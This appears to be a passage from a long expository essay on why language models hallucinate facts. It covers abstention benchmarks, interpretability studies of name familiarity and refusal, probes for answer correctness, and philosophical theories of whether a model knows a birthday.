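*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of what models can recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. The company Artificial Analysis (2025) released the test in November 2025 and found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. A few days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had positive scores, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13.

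Scores have risen quickly since then. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a top score of 33 on the original questions, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, the company replaced that version with a harder one that leaves out questions most models already answered correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. It answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong and leave about 9 per cent unanswered or only partly answered.

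The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best net score, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one about 57 per cent of the time (12/21). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent.

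Which of these models is more reliable depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. A hypothetical model that got 60 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would get 1.6 per cent wrong. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score about 58, well below Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 3 points, it would score 55 and Fable 5.2 about 43.

The rates for Gemini 4 are also evidence that developers can get a capable model to abstain. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91 per cent for that earlier Google model on the original questions. A change in the questions could hardly explain a fall from 91 to 4 per cent, but the scores don't show which part of the training caused it.

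Small models can also abstain. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion weights, has a hallucination rate of 8 per cent, and the smaller MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1 per cent on the original questions. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

The kind of training also affects how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which further training on new facts first lowered a model's hallucination rate and later raised it. Teaching a model more facts is a different task from teaching it to recognise which facts it lacks.

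### Looking the answer up

Web search avoids much of the problem, since the model can read a date instead of recalling it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors here, because a program could in principle compare each statement with the source and remove any that don't match. Models still add details that a source doesn't contain, even when the prompt tells them not to. But OpenAI reported that it had reduced such errors in GPT-4 more than errors in facts recalled from memory.

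Even a database built only from the training data could help, because it would store titles and dates exactly, while a model may fail to store or recall them. It should be especially useful for publications, which appear often enough in the data for the database to include nearly all of them.

Search can't supply a fact that nobody has published, and Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent for that reason. Right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. A model that searched for Kalai's birthday might well find their paper, which gives only the season and prints three wrong dates beside his name.

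## Familiar and unfamiliar names and how a model decides whether to answer

To decline a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the date. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The model was given an unfamiliar name in the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no sign that this was a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". When the same question came from a user talking to an assistant, the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a sports figure called Michael Batkin. The weights were the same both times, so something in the conversational setting must have stopped the guess.

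### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to approximate part of Haiku's computation using about 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that appears for only some inputs and often matches something people can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others as an answer was produced, then checked the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

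In the Batkin question, features related to sport make the name of a sport more likely. A group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" makes an apology more likely, and its effect is stronger here. The conversational format activates this group, so it seems to be on by default for any question from a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, and these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

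If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate others labelled "known entity" and "known answer", which suppress the "can't answer" group. Haiku then answers "Basketball". Features linked to Jordan and general features that favour any sport both support that word.

The general features explain why a model can make up an answer when its refusal is suppressed. If it answers even though nothing links the name to a sport, these features still push it strongly towards naming one.

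### Andrej Karpathy's paper

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. The researchers changed these features in all four cases:

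| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names someone else's paper | Weakened | Eventually declines |

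So Haiku probably answered the Karpathy question because his name was familiar, and then named a paper that suited a deep learning researcher. It may have stored one of his real papers and failed to recall it. Whether or not it had, the "known answer" features were active even though the model couldn't produce a right answer.

The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those prompts.

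A famous name doesn't always make a model more likely to err. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions with a right and a wrong candidate scientist. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. With one Claude setting, the error rate was 17 per cent in those cases and 34 per cent in the others. The errors seemed to come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an institution, and Karpathy's association with deep learning may have had the same effect.

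### Recognising names in Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues were building on Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who studied Google's small Gemma 2 models. Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then gave each feature a score:

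separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state, much as Nanda and colleagues had done with the Othello model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When the researchers instead changed the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction, it declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about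 Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe.

The features also affect recall. In the last step of recall that Geva and colleagues described, attention from the end of the sentence extracts the answer from the name's hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues found that this attention is weaker for unknown names, and that strengthening the "unknown" feature weakens the attention even for known names.

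The features were found using the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. The model apparently learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pre-training, and post-training connected that distinction to refusals.

However, a model's "I don't know" doesn't always reflect what it has stored. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model told to act as a preschool student avoided a question about the square root of 27, which it otherwise answered correctly. Playing a child had strengthened its "I don't know" features, which respond partly to what the character would know.

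### Familiarity arrives before the facts

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. The names included those of 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, with similar sets for cities, writers and musicians.

The AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Simple statistics of the model's internal activity, taken before it began to answer, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size. They separated famous names from real but obscure ones about equally well, so odd spellings alone don't explain the result.

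Accuracy depended much more on size. From smallest to largest, the four models got all five answers fully correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model could therefore recognise Robert Lewandowski's name without being able to describe him reliably. A typical mistake was to identify an athlete correctly but add an invented title.

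The models also hardly ever used the signal to decline. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and refused twice.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Recognising a name is different from predicting whether one can answer a particular question about it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to make that prediction. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to estimate the share that were correct, which they called P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, their largest model separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for guessing the missing last word of a passage.

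The estimate also changed with the information in the prompt. The model gave itself an 18 per cent chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the estimate rose to 78 per cent.

But a model could do well on this test just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of the same size, A and B, with different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right:

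| Which model answered correctly | Average estimate by A | Average estimate by B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| Only B | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six percentage points, so most of what P(IK) measured on these questions was not specific to the model.

In the closest test to the birthday case, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) asked six open models for the birth years of about 16,000 notable people. They had already used other trivia questions to compute the average hidden state before right answers and before wrong ones. They then scored each birth-year question by how far its hidden state lay along the direction given by the difference between those averages. These scores predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83. The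 confidence that the models stated as a percentage had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64, so their hidden states contained information that their stated confidence mostly left out.

As a control, the researchers trained a classifier on only the text of the question, as encoded by a different model. It scored 0.58 to 0.72 on the birth years, worse than the hidden states for each of the six models. The hidden states therefore seem to add some information, although much of the signal may be how famous the person is. In one model, the correct answers with the highest scores included those for Einstein and Darwin. The answer for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored high, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

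Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows why such controls matter. The model Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It got about two-thirds of the obscure older questions wrong but never declined one. A recent date in the question, rather than a missing fact, seems to have triggered its refusals. Its hidden states predicted correct answers hardly better than the wording of the questions did. Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states predicted them better than the wording did by 21 to 25 percentage points on two standard sets of questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it otherwise answered confidently and wrongly, which may explain the difference.

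Predictions made before a model starts responding may also be less useful if the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, and 0.76 for a more flexible probe.

### When the signal doesn't stop the answer

A model can have information about its own ignorance and still guess, and marking schemes that reward guessing give developers little reason to prevent this. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the balance between the two responses in ten open models:

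margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins a refusal

The model usually answers if the margin is positive. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on questions with no definite answer and questions whose source text lacked the necessary information. The margin was generally lower for these than for answerable questions, but still positive for 27 per cent of them on average. Parts of the network that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while parts that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that used the activity of these parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

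In Haiku, by contrast, refusal is the default and recognition has to suppress it. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different kinds of question, but developers have also clearly trained their models differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8 per cent of its test subjects correctly. Llama declined more often, so it described 30 per cent falsely, compared with 58.7 per cent for Gemma. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often declined to describe people they didn't recognise, while others always wrote a confident biography.

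Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at judging which questions it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, taught new facts to seven models. All seven became more accurate, but six became worse at this judgement. One model's accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Further training on the judgements raised the AUROC to 0.79 and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy. If a model judged by checking whether it had stored the answer, learning new facts should have updated its judgements without further training.

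### The birthday of a moderately known person

A signal that tracks only familiarity can score very well on a test and still fail for someone like Kalai. Suppose we ask a model for the birthdays of 10,000 people. It recognises 1,000 of the names and has stored birthdays for 400 of them. If it answers whenever it recognises the name, it avoids 9,000 guesses but still gets about 600 birthdays wrong.

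Ignoring lucky guesses, familiarity would predict right answers with an AUROC of

1 − ½ × 600 / 9,600 ≈ 0.97

All 400 stored birthdays belong to people with familiar names, but so do 600 of the 9,600 missing ones. Familiarity can't separate these two groups, so its AUROC among the 1,000 people with familiar names would be 0.5.

Kalai is probably one of the 600 for many models. His name appears on many papers, and ChatGPT could name the university where he wrote his dissertation, but few texts mention his birthday. This makes him more like Karpathy than Batkin. If DeepSeek-V3 works like Haiku, recognising his name may have suppressed a refusal and left a general tendency to name a date. Kalai and colleagues didn't examine its hidden states, so we can't rule out that the model had only a weak tendency to decline.

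These findings are evidence that models have some information about what they have learned. Without it, a model would treat Jordan and Batkin alike, and changing a hidden state wouldn't switch it between answering and declining. A defender of the correlational view can reply that familiarity is a fact about text. "Michael Joordan" is unfamiliar because that string of letters is rare, and a model can detect this without representing any basketball player. That seems right, so recognising a name is weak evidence that a model represents the person. But the model does use familiarity in deciding whether to answer, so its willingness to answer is some evidence of what it has learned.

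People also mistake familiarity for knowledge. Fu and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat, who argued that people infer a feeling of knowing from whatever cues come to mind, rather than by inspecting the memory itself. Someone can be sure they know an actor's name and then fail to produce it.

People rarely make that mistake about a colleague's birthday, though, partly because they know they seldom learn that kind of fact. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku may similarly be making a plausible guess about whether it is likely to have the answer, based on who the question is about. The guess would be more reliable if it also took account of the kind of fact requested. A model that had learned that it was likely to have stored a researcher's field, but not their birthday, could have declined the question about Kalai without checking for the date.

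## Obama and Chicago, or wrong answers produced like right ones

Barack Obama taught law in Chicago and began his political career there, so many texts mention him and the city together. A model that has learned this link can correctly name the city where he taught. The same link can lead it to write that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. This error draws on something the model has learned about Obama, unlike a random birthday given for someone it has learned nothing about.

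The example comes from researchers who in 2025 compared how models produce right and wrong answers. In their version, Obama studied in Chicago. That looks like a human error of the same kind, since he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Errors that depend on the name

The researchers ran 12,293 queries on two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each query asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, with prompts such as "The birth date of [name] is". To test whether a wrong answer depended on the name, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the last token, the route models usually use to extract a stored fact. If this changed the model's probabilities a lot, they called the error an associated hallucination. If it changed them little, the model would have written much the same thing for anyone, and they called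 the error unassociated.

Inside the models, associated errors looked much like right answers. In both cases, strong signals from the name reached the last token in the middle layers, and the model concentrated its probability on a few answers. With unassociated errors, the signals were weaker and the model spread its probability over many answers.

Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they put an error in the associated group when it depended on the name. But the sorting didn't guarantee that associated errors would be hard to detect, since their hidden states could still have differed from those of right answers in some other way. So the researchers trained detectors to separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA, where 0.5 is chance.

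| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views of the person's Wikipedia article | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views alone detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states do, so much of what the detectors pick up may be the person's obscurity. Obscurity doesn't help detect associated errors, which are more common for popular subjects, so a model that declines only when a name is unfamiliar would miss them too.

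At a moderate threshold, the best detector caught 60 per cent of associated errors but also flagged 32 per cent of right answers. For unassociated errors, the best detector caught 87 per cent and flagged 7.5 per cent of right answers.

Asking a model the same question several times is also less useful for detecting associated errors. The consistency of five answers separated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.84 when the errors were unassociated, but only 0.62 when they were associated. The check Kalai and colleagues tried, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, would therefore miss many associated errors. A model that links Obama with Chicago may well answer "Chicago" both times.

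The researchers then trained LLaMA to decline to answer. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. It also declined 28 per cent of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate these two groups. After training on 1,000 associated errors, it declined only 33 per cent even of new questions of that kind. The researchers' explanation is that the hidden states behind associated errors vary from person to person, which leaves no common pattern for the model to learn.

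### Competing associations

A model that links Obama with Chicago has probably also read that he was born in Honolulu. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain such errors as a competition in which the wrong association is the stronger one. They measure how strongly a group of words s in the input promotes a phrase o in the output:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output)]

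The words in s have to appear in order but needn't be next to each other. Ψ is zero if they make no difference and positive if they make the phrase more likely. If the groups act independently, their effects add up:

log P(o | input) = log P(o) + sum of Ψ(o, s) over all groups s in the input

In one example, a text describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". Elvis Crespo fits the description, but the model Olmo-7B may write "Elton John", who is English. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because John composed songs for the film.

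Suppose the two names start out equally likely. The words "singer" and "El" add 4 to John's total and 1 to Crespo's, and "born in New York" adds 2 to Crespo's. John then leads by 4 to 3, which makes him e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as Crespo. If "Lion King" adds another 1.5 to John's total, he becomes about 12 times as likely, even though not having watched a film isn't evidence that someone wrote its songs.

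If one wrong association dominates, the model makes a confident error. If no association is strong, as with a very rare fact, the answer depends largely on chance. These two cases roughly match associated and unassociated hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues tested their account on false statements that models had already made. For each statement, they searched the prompt for the words that most promoted it. They then kept half of the prompt, replaced the rest in several ways, including with random tokens, and counted how often the false statement came back. It came back 46.5 per cent of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 42.5 per cent for Olmo-7B. With standard methods for finding influential words, the best results were 19.8 and 27.5 per cent.

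When a user asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper and gave it only a link, the model described a different, very famous paper about an optimisation method called Adam. It still named that paper when the prompt contained only parts of the link and, instead of the request, gibberish or a sentence about a cat.

Olmo's training data are public, so Sun and colleagues could also search them for the source of its errors. They measured what share of the documents containing the triggering words also contained the false phrase. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the triggering words reproduced the error. That is good evidence that many of these errors come from words that occur together in the training text, as the correlational view predicts.

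But the same formula also describes right answers. "Obama" and "born" together promote "Honolulu", which is an association too. Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer can give many combinations of words their own nearly independent representations, so the link from "Obama" and "born" to Honolulu can be separate from the general link between Obama and Chicago. In a simplified model of training, they also find that frequent combinations get the strongest training signal, so the specific link may remain too weak to outweigh the general one. On this account, the error comes from learning one association better than another, and the model may still have information about both cities.

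*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* gives a related explanation for reasoning errors. Late in training, chains of steps a model often follows collapse into shortcuts, which can produce wrong answers when the intermediate steps matter.

### Reading truth from hidden states

The poor detection of associated errors is a problem for a line of research that tries to read truth from a model's hidden states. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, describe two influential methods from 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states of statements selected as true or false. Burns and colleagues did without these labels. They added "True" or "False" to each statement and searched for a direction in the hidden states that gave consistent verdicts on the two versions:

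P(true | version with "True") + P(true | version with "False") = 1

Marks and Tegmark later reported that a single direction for truth carried over between different kinds of fact. Orgad and colleagues looked at models' own answers and found the strongest signs of error at the tokens that contain the answer. But their probes worked less well on other kinds of task, so they concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness rather than one.

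Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes had failed on negated statements, found that Azaria and Mitchell's method and that of Burns and colleagues both work poorly when the statements change in basic ways. A probe can also easily satisfy the consistency condition without tracking truth. For example, a probe that tracked whether most people believe a statement would also generally give opposite verdicts on the statement and its negation.

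Bhandari and colleagues tried to prevent probes from relying on clues such as the length of an answer. They collected answers to trivia questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, added "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to tell whether the added word correctly described the answer. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word was useful by itself. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions. Without further training, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third set on more obscure subjects.

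Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models encode a signal of correctness that carries over to new questions. But their design excludes fewer shortcuts than they suggest. If short answers are usually right, a probe can learn that "True" suits short answers and "False" suits long ones. A small neural network can learn this shortcut, and the best probes were small neural networks. A linear probe can't combine the two clues unless the model has already combined them. The best linear probes scored 0.61 to 0.71 on the trivia questions, so there is probably a real but weak signal.

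### Whether hidden states contain more than the output

We may learn little from even a successful probe that we couldn't learn from the model's output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) initially reported the opposite in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used fifty questions to compute the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, then ranked the possible answers to new questions by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. For a small Gemma model, this method picked the right answer to 66.5 per cent of multiple-choice science questions, compared with 44.4 per cent when the answers were ranked by the probability the model gave to their words.

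The revised version of their paper was retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. It covers 12 models, and in all 36 comparisons the direction did worse than the best method that used only the output. The exception to the general pattern is TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The original result seems to have depended on comparing the direction with a weak alternative.

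*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also reports small benefits from adding hidden states to information from the output. The AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task and 0.03 to 0.06 on another. Kazei suggests that the benefit might be small because a model's hidden states must reflect whether it will decline to answer, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world as well as the answer.

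*Revealing economic facts* (2025), however, reports that a linear model trained on hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Hidden states can therefore contain facts that don't reach the output, as the experiments on failed recall also suggest. But getting a better estimate from the hidden states is different from finding a sign in them that the answer the model has just written is wrong.

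### A verdict that ignores the question

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what truth probes rely on in 12 models with up to 70 billion weights. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then kept the model from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's prediction changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same for others, which they call answer-anchored. For answer-anchored cases, the prediction also stayed largely the same when they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer.

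Question-anchored answers were more often right and tended to concern popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones tended to concern obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues suggest that models use the link between question and answer when they have stored the fact, and otherwise rely on patterns in the answer itself.

An answer-anchored verdict can hardly track truth if the answer is short. "Columbia" is right if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, but wrong if it asks for the capital of Georgia. A probe that gives the same verdict without the question must be using something other than truth, such as how typical or hesitant the answer looks. Longer answers are different because they may restate the question.

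Question-anchored verdicts are more promising. Luo and colleagues took right answers and replaced the subject of each question with the subject of another question, chosen at random. The verdicts changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for the others, so these probes respond to whether the subject and the answer belong together. But a random replacement usually creates an unconnected pair, such as Obama and Tokyo. The hard case is Obama and Chicago, which are connected, but not as a person and his birthplace.

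### Tokens and propositions

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) offers a philosophical explanation for this difficulty. The essay starts from a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that language models blend things that tend to occur together and contain nothing "corresponding to a proposition". A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that Obama was born in Honolulu. Only propositions can be true or false, since "Obama" and "Honolulu" are neither. The argument then runs as follows:

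1. To avoid false statements, a model must represent truth.
2. To represent truth, it must represent the things that are true or false, which are propositions.
3. Current models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no adequate representation of propositions.
4. They therefore can't reliably avoid false statements.

The essay calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that nothing in the training data reliably marks which statements are true. The distinction is useful because a model trained only on true sentences could still combine parts of them into a false one, much as the Obama example combines his name, a birth and Chicago.

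But the first premise is too strong. A pocket calculator gives correct sums without representing any proposition as true. A language model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer. The results from Artificial Analysis show that current models differ enormously in how often they do this, and a flaw common to all language models can't explain that difference.

The third premise depends on what counts as representing a proposition. The essay requires a separate unit that has a truth value, that developers can change without affecting other units, and that training or some other mechanism links to a state of affairs. Models do badly on the second condition. The essay cites an experiment in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

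But people would probably fail this condition too. Nobody has shown that the brain stores each belief in a separate unit, and learning one fact can disturb our memory of another. The essay also concedes that models represent simple propositions, though each is distributed over a vast number of vectors. That makes its claim much weaker than Pinker's. The edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome support the concession, because they affected much more than a single sentence.

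The essay is right that a model may represent a connection without clearly representing which connection it is. A model with a strong link between Obama and Chicago but only a weak one between Obama, birth and Honolulu has part of what it needs to represent the proposition that Obama was born in Honolulu. This is a matter of degree, since models usually do take account of the relation in the question. The essay proposes a research programme to remedy this by giving each basic proposition its own direction in the model's vectors. Even if this worked, a model would still have no direction for a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

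### Where the correlational view is right

For associated hallucinations, the correlational view is right that the same recall process can produce both true and false answers. It is also right that, in the models studied, the hidden states only weakly distinguish the two. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that the answer is true.

The model mistakenly answers Chicago because it has some information about Obama and uses it to answer the wrong question. Someone who had never heard of him would have no reason to choose Chicago over Tokyo, so the mistake doesn't show that the model is ignorant of the subject.

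DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai look like unassociated errors, because they varied from one attempt to the next. An associated birthday error would be more stable. Beethoven was baptised on 17 December 1770, and many texts give that date beside his name, while his exact birth date is uncertain. A model that gave 17 December as his birthday might do so every time and with high probability. Checking a biography would reveal the mistake, but repeating the question or testing whether the model recognizes his name would not.

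The main evidence on detection comes from two base models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which completed short sentences about four kinds of fact without generating any reasoning first. Much other work on probes also uses small open models, although Luo and colleagues and Sun and colleagues included models with 70 billion weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper suggests that commercial models can make associated errors too. A larger model that generates reasoning before answering might recall Honolulu and detect the conflict with Chicago, but these studies of associated errors didn't test that.

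## Whether a model that gives the right birthday knows it

Suppose a model gives four people's birthdays correctly. For Albert Einstein, it answers 14 March, a date that many texts mention. For Ellen Garside, an invented botanist, it gives a date that appeared only once in its training data, on a web page. It has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday, so it guesses a date at random and happens to be right. For Pete Morrow, an invented drummer, it gives the right date if the prompt uses the words "Question" and "Answer", but a wrong one if the prompt uses "Q" and "A".

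All four would get full marks on a test that grades answers only as right or wrong. Most people would still say the model didn't know Kalai's birthday, and philosophers try to explain why with theories of knowledge.

### Five theories and four birthdays

Philosophers mostly agree that nobody can know something false. They disagree about what else knowledge requires:

- **True belief:** believing something and being right is enough.
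- **Justified true belief:** the believer also needs good reasons or evidence.
- **Reliable or truth-tracking belief:** the belief has to come from a process that is usually right, or be one that the person wouldn't hold if it were false.
- **Intellectual virtue:** the person has to be right because of an ability or trait that aims at the truth, and not by luck.
- **Successful action:** the belief has to work as a guide to what to do or expect.

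The table assumes for now that a model can have beliefs.

| Theory | Einstein (many sources) | Garside (one source) | Kalai (lucky guess) | Morrow (one wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Yes: the model is confident of one date | Yes, if it is confident | No: a guess isn't a belief | Doubtful: its answers conflict |
| Justified true belief | Yes, if agreement among texts is a justification | Doubtful: nothing confirms the page | No: nothing supports the date | Doubtful: it has a source but no stable belief |
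| Reliable or truth-tracking belief | Yes: the answer depends on the real date | It may track the truth without being reliable | No: the guess has no link to his birth | Yes in one wording, no across wordings |
| Intellectual virtue | Yes, if recall is an ability that aims at truth | The same, but the ability is weaker | No: it is right by luck | Partly: the wording deserves some credit |
| Successful action | Yes, if it can use the date in other answers | Only if it can do more than repeat the date | No: the next guess will probably be wrong | Only when the prompt has the right wording |

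Kalai's birthday is the hardest case for the action theory. Once the model has written his birthday, the date is in the text, and the model can use it to work out his star sign correctly. Plato noticed the problem in the *Meno*, where a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa arrives just as surely as one who knows the way. The difference between correct opinion and knowledge appears only in the next conversation, when the model will probably give another date.

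Garside's birthday shows why many philosophers think knowledge requires more than justified true belief. Suppose the web page confused her with another Ellen Garside who has the same birthday. The model then has a true belief from a respectable source, but it is right by coincidence. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples of this kind in 1963. Most people want to say that the model doesn't know the birthday. A truth-tracking theory gives that result, because the page would have printed the namesake's date even if the botanist had been born on a different day.

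If the page is accurate, whether the model's belief is reliable depends on which process we assess. Suppose the model has read the birthdays of 100 people once each, has stored 30 of them, and guesses the other 70. Recalling a stored date always gives the right answer, but answering questions about such people gives the right answer about 30 per cent of the time. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such processes the generality problem. The choice would matter less if the model declined to answer the other 70 questions, because all its answers about these people would then be right.

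Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that models can be reliable but denies that reliability produces knowledge. On this account, a knower has to understand why a claim is true or, failing that, consistently assess how reliable its source is, whereas a model only passes on information that people have already justified. By this standard, none of the four birthdays counts as knowledge, but the standard may exclude many people's knowledge too, since few people who know Einstein's birthday remember where they learned it, let alone whether they assessed the source.

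### Definitions that researchers could test

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) rewrote five definitions of knowledge as conditions for a language model to meet. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, what they thought of the original definitions. The five include Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and that we can't analyse it as belief plus something else, but they don't include reliability and truth-tracking as a separate theory.

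In their terms, a model believes a statement p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. To believe that Einstein was born on 14 March, it has to favour that date clearly over the others. They also define a stricter kind of belief, which they write as belief⁺:

1. The model believes p.
2. It believes every statement q that follows from p.
3. It believes no statement q that implies that p is false.

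The respondents read each definition in plain language, without these formal conditions, and rated it from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes⁺ it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
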